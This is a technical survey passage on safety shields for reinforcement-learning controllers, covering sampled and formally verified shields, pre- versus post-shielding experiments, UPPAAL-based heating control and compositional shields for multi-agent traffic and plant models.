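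This is a good reason to avoid an agent trained with a penalty for failure, but it does not make random play the hardest test. Hitting the ball keeps it alive, and a random agent hits it often. When Brorholt and colleagues simulated random play under the 2025 shield, the agent hit the ball more than necessary. A strategy trained only to save hits, without a shield, never hit the ball, which died in all 10,000 runs. An agent that hits only when the shield forces it to would repeatedly bring the ball to the edge of the safe set and depend on the shield being right each time. The strategy that Stratego learned under the shield comes closer to this, since it also tries to save hits. It had no failures in 10,000 runs, though that is a hundredth of the runs in the 2023 test. A strategy that the learner had trained to make the ball die using only allowed actions would be an even harder test.

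### Rigorous reachability analysis

An alternative to sampling is to compute a set that provably contains every state the system can reach from a cell. The set may also include unreachable states, so the relation can have extra transitions, but it never misses one, which makes the shield safe by construction. Brorholt and colleagues did this for the ball with JuliaReach, a toolbox for reachability analysis. They replaced the random damping with an arbitrary choice from the same range, so the result holds for every possible bounce.

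JuliaReach divides each control period into small time steps, and the precision of the result depends on their size. At γ = 0.01 and a step of 0.002 seconds, the computation took 24.5 hours and classified the initial state as unsafe. With a step of 0.001 seconds, it produced a shield after 41 hours and 5 minutes. Sampling with n = 4 was about 130 times faster, taking 19 minutes on the same grid. At γ = 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists, while sampling found a shield with 16 points per dimension.

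The ball is an easy case for this kind of analysis because its motion between bounces is linear. The computation still takes two days, partly because of the bounces and partly because it must answer 7.2 million questions, one for each combination of cell and action, at an average of about 20 milliseconds each. Two days may be acceptable for a one-off computation if the controller will run for years, but systems with nonlinear motion would need more time per question.

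When the group overlaid the two shields, they allowed the same actions almost everywhere, with the JuliaReach shield slightly stricter. This comparison is better evidence for the sampled shield than the test runs, because it covers what the shield allows across the whole grid and does not depend on an agent. But the comparison exists only for the ball, and the group left formal verification of finished shields to future work.

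### Guaranteed bounds in UPPAAL Tiga

The Aalborg group can also get guaranteed shields from UPPAAL Tiga, the solver for timed games. Tiga can handle integers but not a continuously changing speed or water level, so the method tracks a lower and an upper integer bound for each variable and uses Tiga to solve the game on those bounds.

In *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga* (2019), Larsen, le Coent and colleagues obtained the bounds with Euler's method, which approximates a curved path by short straight steps. Their version surrounds the approximate state with a ball in the state space and calculates how fast the ball's radius must grow for the true state to stay inside. For a cruise control, the resulting strategy was only slightly more cautious than an earlier one without a guarantee.

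The method failed on the stormwater pond that the group had modelled in 2021, because the bounds quickly grew too large to store as integers. *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues) suggests that this happened partly because the ball gives every variable the same error. In dry weather, for example, the rain intensity is exactly zero, but the ball still makes it uncertain.

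Their 2023 method instead uses an exact formula for the motion, where one exists. It also assumes that the system is monotone, meaning that a state at least as high as another in every variable remains so as both evolve. The method then only has to follow the corners of the box between the bounds for one period, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It also records the lowest and highest values within the period, so its guarantee covers every instant, unlike that of the grid game.

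In the cruise control, the new bounds were as tight as possible, while Euler's method needed 60 steps per period to come close. For the pond, Goorden and colleagues computed a guaranteed controller for the next 5 hours in 2 minutes on a laptop, but for 6 hours the computation ran out of memory even with 200 GB. A short horizon may be enough if the controller regularly recomputes its plan from new weather forecasts.

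However, the class of systems is narrow. Sudden changes may occur only at fixed intervals, which excludes a bouncing ball because it bounces whenever it reaches the ground. The group named the bouncing ball as a goal for future work.

### Shields from finite models

Most other research on shields starts from a model that is already finite. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* assumes that someone has written a finite model of the environment that covers everything the real system might do. Its example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The model divides the water level into one-litre steps, and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because up to 6 more litres could enter before the valve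 may close again.

No sampling is necessary here, and the shield is exact for the model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Writing the model is the hard part. A tank with known limits on its flows is easy to describe as a finite model, but for the ball, the finite model is the transition relation that the Aalborg group could not compute exactly. In the group's own method, the user supplies differential equations and random events, which engineers can often derive from physics.

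Tempest, a tool from Graz University of Technology, computes shields for finite probabilistic models. For each state and action, it calculates the risk of eventual failure if the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards, and it allows the action if this risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) connects Tempest to the Python libraries that most researchers use for reinforcement learning and adds sound algorithms for games against other agents. Users still have to supply a faithful model, except in a family of grid worlds for which the software generates one. Tempest is limited to small state spaces because it stores every state separately.

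A risk threshold is useful where absolute safety is impossible, but it weakens the shield's guarantee. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can in general both keep the probability of failure within a threshold and allow every strategy that meets it. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one. If the threshold is 50%, a strategy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block some acceptable strategies or allow the unacceptable one.

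Earlier probabilistic shields, which block an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, do not guarantee that the total risk stays within any limit. Heck and colleagues built shields that do, by starting with only the safest actions and allowing others one at a time after checking that the total risk is still within the limit. These shields enforce their limit on every agent, while the percentages from the Aalborg tests measure only one agent's behaviour.

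All these guarantees depend on the model being right. If the inflow of the hot-water tank could reach 2.5 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, which could add 7.5 litres and make the tank overflow. JuliaReach's 41-hour computation likewise covers only bounces that keep at least 85% of the ball's speed.

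## Learning under the shield, from bouncing balls to heating and traffic

Once a shield exists, UPPAAL Stratego can use it to learn a low-cost strategy. For pre-shielding, Brorholt and colleagues combine the shield with the original decision process into a new process where each state has only the allowed actions. The learning algorithm does not change. For post-shielding, the learner trains on the original process.

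In most of the state space, the shield lets the learner choose freely between actions. For the ball and the random walk, nearly every cell is either unsafe or allows both actions, and only a narrow band of cells allows just one. The two methods differ in whether the shield enforces this restriction during training.

In theory, pre-shielding should do at least as well as post-shielding, provided the learner always finds the true optimum. Both methods produce a strategy that uses only allowed actions, but pre-shielding searches for the best such strategy, while post-shielding trains without the shield and so solves a different problem. Real learners fall short of the optimum, so the size of the advantage has to be measured in experiments.

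A late correction can be wasteful, as with the bouncing ball. Under the rules of the 2023 model, hitting a ball rising at 5 m/s adds energy equivalent to 2.4 to 2.9 m of height, while a hit at the top of the arc adds only 0.8 m. If a learner trained without a penalty never hits the ball, the post-shield forces a hit only when waiting another 0.1 seconds would be too late. Since a rising ball slows down, each delay weakens the hit, so the shield makes the weakest hit that is still safe. A learner that trains under the shield can learn that an early hit makes some later ones unnecessary.

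### Pre-shielding against post-shielding

In 2023 Brorholt and colleagues compared the two methods on five models.

| Model | What must hold | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | the player covers a distance of 1 before time 1 | the cost of steps, with fast ones dearer |
| Bouncing ball | the ball keeps bouncing | hits |
| Cruise control | the car does not hit the one in front | distance to the car in front |
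| Boost converter | the output stays within 0.5 V of 15 V | voltage error and switching |
| Oil pump | the oil volume stays between a minimum and a maximum | oil volume, to reduce wear |

The converter and the pump are industrial cases. The pump supplies a consumer whose demand follows a 20-second pattern with random disturbances, and once the controller switches the pump off, it must stay off for two seconds. The shield therefore has to start forbidding the controller from switching the pump off well before the oil runs out.

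The group trained pre-shielded agents, as well as unshielded and post-shielded agents with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. The penalties applied only during training and did not count towards the reported costs. The group repeated each training and evaluation 10 times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition.

Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs, but they violated the safety property. Part of the reduction came from these violations, since a ball that has stopped bouncing needs no more hits. Higher penalties reduced the violations without guaranteeing safety. Among the shielded agents, those trained under the shield outperformed those shielded only after training. For the ball, training under the shield was also faster and gave a much simpler strategy, because the learner spent no time on unsafe states.

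When a post-shield blocks an action, it may have more than one safe action to choose from. The ball has only two actions, so blocking one leaves the other, but a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and two of these may be safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested whether choosing well among the safe actions could make up for the late correction. Their baseline picked a safe action at random. Two alternatives used Stratego to minimise either the number of interventions or the cost, and a third took the safe action that the trained agent rated best.

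| Cruise control agent | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shielded, random choice | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shielded, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shielded, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shielded, agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielded | 6,912 | not applicable |

Following the agent's preference raised the cost by 1.1%. The paper prints this change with a minus sign, but its figures show an increase. Minimising cost reduced it by 5.3% but led to 29% more interventions, presumably because lowering the cost means driving closer to the car in front. Pre-shielding reduced the cost by 39%, so the best correction rule closed only about a seventh of the gap between the random baseline and the pre-shielded agent.

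These figures come from one model, with agents trained for 12,000 runs at a penalty of 10, so the 39% is not a general estimate, but they suggest that most of the loss occurs before the shield intervenes. By then, the car is already in a situation that a shielded learner would have avoided, and none of the remaining actions can undo that.

### A complete run in UPPAAL Coshy

With UPPAAL Coshy, a user can go from a model to a shielded controller through a series of queries. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrated this on the 2025 version of the ball:

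1. Stratego learns a strategy that minimises hits over 120 seconds, with no shield and no penalty for letting the ball die. This is the strategy that never hits the ball and always lets it die.
2. Coshy computes a shield against the location Stop. This takes 218 seconds.
3. The user saves the shield to a file, compresses it with CAAP, which is a separate program, and loads the result back into UPPAAL.
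4. A simulation picks at random among the allowed actions. The ball stays alive, but the player hits it more often than necessary.
5. Stratego repeats the first query with one addition, an instruction to learn under the compressed shield.

The resulting strategy kept the ball alive in every test run and used 34.6 ± 0.6 hits per 120 seconds (99% confidence). The penalised learner of 2023 used about 48 hits and was still unsafe, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the ball models differ slightly.

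In both the first and the last step, the cost function counts only hits, so the whole difference between the two strategies comes from the shield.

### Heating without a shield

Stratego also controls floor heating. That work began in 2016, before the group built grid shields, and floor heating is not among the 2023 benchmarks. The work shows how Stratego's learning works on a large system when nothing is strictly forbidden.

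The 2016 work concerned a Danish family house with eleven heated rooms. Hot water flows through a pipe under each room when its valve is open. Every 15 minutes, sensors report the temperatures and the controller sets the valves. The installed controller used an on-off rule, which opened a valve when the room was below its target temperature and closed it otherwise. The rule ignored the weather, the heat that passes between rooms, and the limited water pressure. When too many valves were open, little water reached the living room, which has the longest pipe.

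Eleven valves have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible settings, so two periods allow about 4.2 million sequences. When Stratego was used to learn a long-term strategy directly, it found sensible settings for only the first two periods and then left the heating off.

The group made two changes. First, the controller learned a new strategy every 15 minutes from the latest temperatures and the weather forecast, and planned only 45 minutes ahead. Second, the group divided the valves into a set of five and a set of six. Stratego learned settings for the five while the on-off rule controlled the six, then learned settings for the six with the five fixed. This reduced the choice in each period from 2,048 combined settings to 32 for the first set and 64 for the second. The division is a heuristic and can miss the best combination.

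In simulations, the new controller kept the house closer to its target temperatures than the on-off rule did. It performed about as well as a controller that tried all 2,048 settings for the next period, and took roughly a tenth of the time.

Agesen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, connected Stratego to the gateway and valves used in the real house, while a simulation supplied the room temperatures. They measured discomfort as

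D = ∫ Σᵢ Wᵢ · (Tᵢ − Gᵢ)² dt,

where Tᵢ is the temperature of room i, Gᵢ its target and Wᵢ its importance. Using weather recorded in five cities in early 2016, they found 37% to 52% less discomfort than with on-off control and 2% to 12% lower use of hot water. In Aalborg, the score fell from 14,583 to 8,342. The advantage remained almost as large when they changed the heat-exchange constants in the controller's model by up to 20%, an important test because nobody knows these constants exactly for a real house.

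This formula allows a cold room. It penalizes a large deviation more than a small one, but the controller may accept a large deviation if that improves the total. A shield can only help if some safe strategy exists, and a strict temperature limit might have been impossible to keep in some of the tests. In Anadyr, in the far east of Russia, Stratego's discomfort score was still almost 180 times as high as in Aalborg.

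Later work added the price of electricity. Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego*, studied a model of a four-room experimental house with a heat pump. The room thermostats kept their simple on-off rule, and Stratego controlled only the intensity of the pump. Electricity prices vary by the hour and are known a day ahead, so the controller can heat the floors while power is cheap. Its objective adds two terms at each moment:

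(1 − W) · cost + W · √(Σᵢ (G − Tᵢ)²).

The weight W, between 0 and 1, sets how much comfort matters. At W = 0 the controller would minimise only the heating cost. With a fixed target temperature, heating cost fell by up to 39% compared with on-off control, at similar comfort. For an older type of pump that can only be on or off, the saving was 33%. Replacing the fixed target with a band 1 °C wide, or lowering the target at night and when the residents were out, raised the saving to between 46% and 49%.

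These savings were measured in simulation. Hasrat and colleagues used recorded data to estimate a model of how heat moves through the house, then used that model both to learn the strategies and to evaluate them. They also tested the controller with noise in its model, because the task would be too easy if that model perfectly matched the simulated house.

In *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues extended the approach to six apartments that share a heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. They estimated the thermal model from a year of sensor data from the occupied building. This controller, too, trades cost against comfort. At a similar level of comfort, energy costs were 43% lower than with the building's existing control, which adjusts the heating to the outdoor temperature.

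In 2021, Goorden and colleagues studied storm-water ponds. A pond that holds rainwater for longer releases cleaner water, because more dirt settles, but a full pond can overflow in the next storm. The group treated overflow as a safety violation and pollution as a quantity to minimize. Under Stratego's timed-game method, the learner could reduce pollution only within a strategy that prevents overflow for every rainfall the forecast allows. The pond model therefore never permits an overflow in exchange for cleaner water, whereas the heating objective can favor a cold room if it saves enough on electricity.

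### One shield per car

The floor-heating controller became manageable when the group divided the valves between two learners. A shield is harder to divide, because the safety of one part may depend on what the others do. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) develops a way to do it, using finite models with a discretised state space and exactly known transitions.

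Their main example is a line of cars on a road. The front car drives at random, and each of the others has its own controller, which chooses every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. A controller observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Each of these distances must stay above 0 and below 200 m. Cars that collide are damaged and stop.

A joint shield for all cars would have to cover every combination of speeds and distances. For only three cars, the group stopped the computation after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. They then made the problem smaller by lowering the maximum distance from 200 m to 50 m. The joint shield then took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds.

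Separate shields still need some coordination, however. A car in the middle of the line cannot stop the car behind from running into it, and after such a collision it stands still and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. A shield that allows for every possible behaviour of the car behind therefore finds no safe strategy.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving a large system correct one component at a time. The cars are numbered from the back of the line. The shield of car 1 guarantees that car 1 will not hit car 2, and assumes nothing about the other controllers. The shield of car 2 can then assume that car 1 will not hit car 2 from behind, and guarantees that car 2 will not hit car 3. In general, the shield of agent i must guarantee its own safety property φᵢ, given the properties φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ that earlier shields guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues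 proved that the shields together keep the whole system safe, provided that they allow at least one joint action in every state.

The fixed order rules out circular arguments, in which each of two agents relies on a guarantee that holds only if the other's does. The cars do not need to communicate while driving, since these guarantees are already built into their shields. However, separate shields must forbid any manoeuvre that is safe only because two cars carry it out together, while a joint shield could allow it.

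Computing one car's shield for the full distance of 200 m took 6.5 seconds. All the controlled cars face the same task, so the group reused this shield for the nine controllers in a line of ten cars.

### Learning one agent at a time

Nine cars with three actions each have 19,683 joint actions, too many for a single learner to explore well. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use cascading learning, in which the agents train one after another. An agent can train once every agent that affects it has a finished strategy. Because the shields prevent any car from being hit from behind, a car's experience depends only on the traffic ahead. Training therefore runs from the front of the line to the back, in the opposite order to the guarantees, and each car trains in the same traffic it will meet later.

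Each car minimises only its own distance to the car in front, so the result may not be best for the group. A car might get a few metres closer to the one in front by driving in a way that makes it harder for the car behind to follow. But if each learner finds a unique optimum, no car can change its strategy without increasing at least one car's distance to the car in front.

The group measured cost as the sum of all distances over 100 seconds. Dividing by nine cars and 100 observations gives the average gap.

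| Method for ten cars | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice under the shields | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Cascading learning under the shields, best result | 26,435 | 29 m |
| MAPPO without a shield, best result | 16,854 | 19 m |

A single learner that controlled all nine cars under the shields barely improved on random choice. The researchers also tested MAPPO, a standard method for training several neural-network agents together, with a penalty of 1,600 for every second in an unsafe state, which they chose after trying a range of values. Its best strategy achieved a lower cost than cascading learning by driving very close and accepting the risk of a crash, whereas the shielded cars had no violations. MAPPO's results also varied widely between training runs, and many ended with costs above 100,000, mostly because of penalties.

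The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a tank. The units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers, and some can buy more from outside at prices that change over time. No tank may exceed 50 litres, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these, unit 9, cannot ensure this alone, because its outside supplier cannot meet the full demand. The group therefore required every unit, not only the two that supply the consumers, to keep its tank from running empty. With these stronger guarantees, computing all the shields took less than a second. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner and 291 for the best MAPPO result.

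Someone has to find suitable guarantees, as the plant example shows. Brorholt and colleagues supplied them by hand and called finding them "an art". Their safety guarantee is absolute, unlike that of the sampled shields, but it holds for the discretised model, and they left the extension to continuous systems for future work.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) automated the search for guarantees and removed the need for a fixed order. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. Without coordination, each agent's shield must forbid 1, even if the best outcome is for the first agent to choose 1 and the second 0. If the second agent guarantees that it will always choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1.

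Their method generates many contracts, each a combination of such promises. For each contract, it checks that the promises together imply safety for the whole system. It then solves a safety game in which every combination of the agents' allowed actions must keep all the promises. Because the game covers all the promises at once, agents can rely on one another's promises circularly without making the proof unsound. During training, a selection algorithm tries the approved contracts and favours those that give the team the highest reward.

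In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways, because the others might step off their plates. If they are guaranteed to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

This flexibility loses some of the speed advantage of separate shields, because the game tracks the joint state of all agents and the status of every promise. The method of Adalat and colleagues also requires a finite model. Their version of the car example has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and distances up to 20, far smaller than the line of ten cars from 2024. The search examined 12,001 contracts for this version and approved 22.
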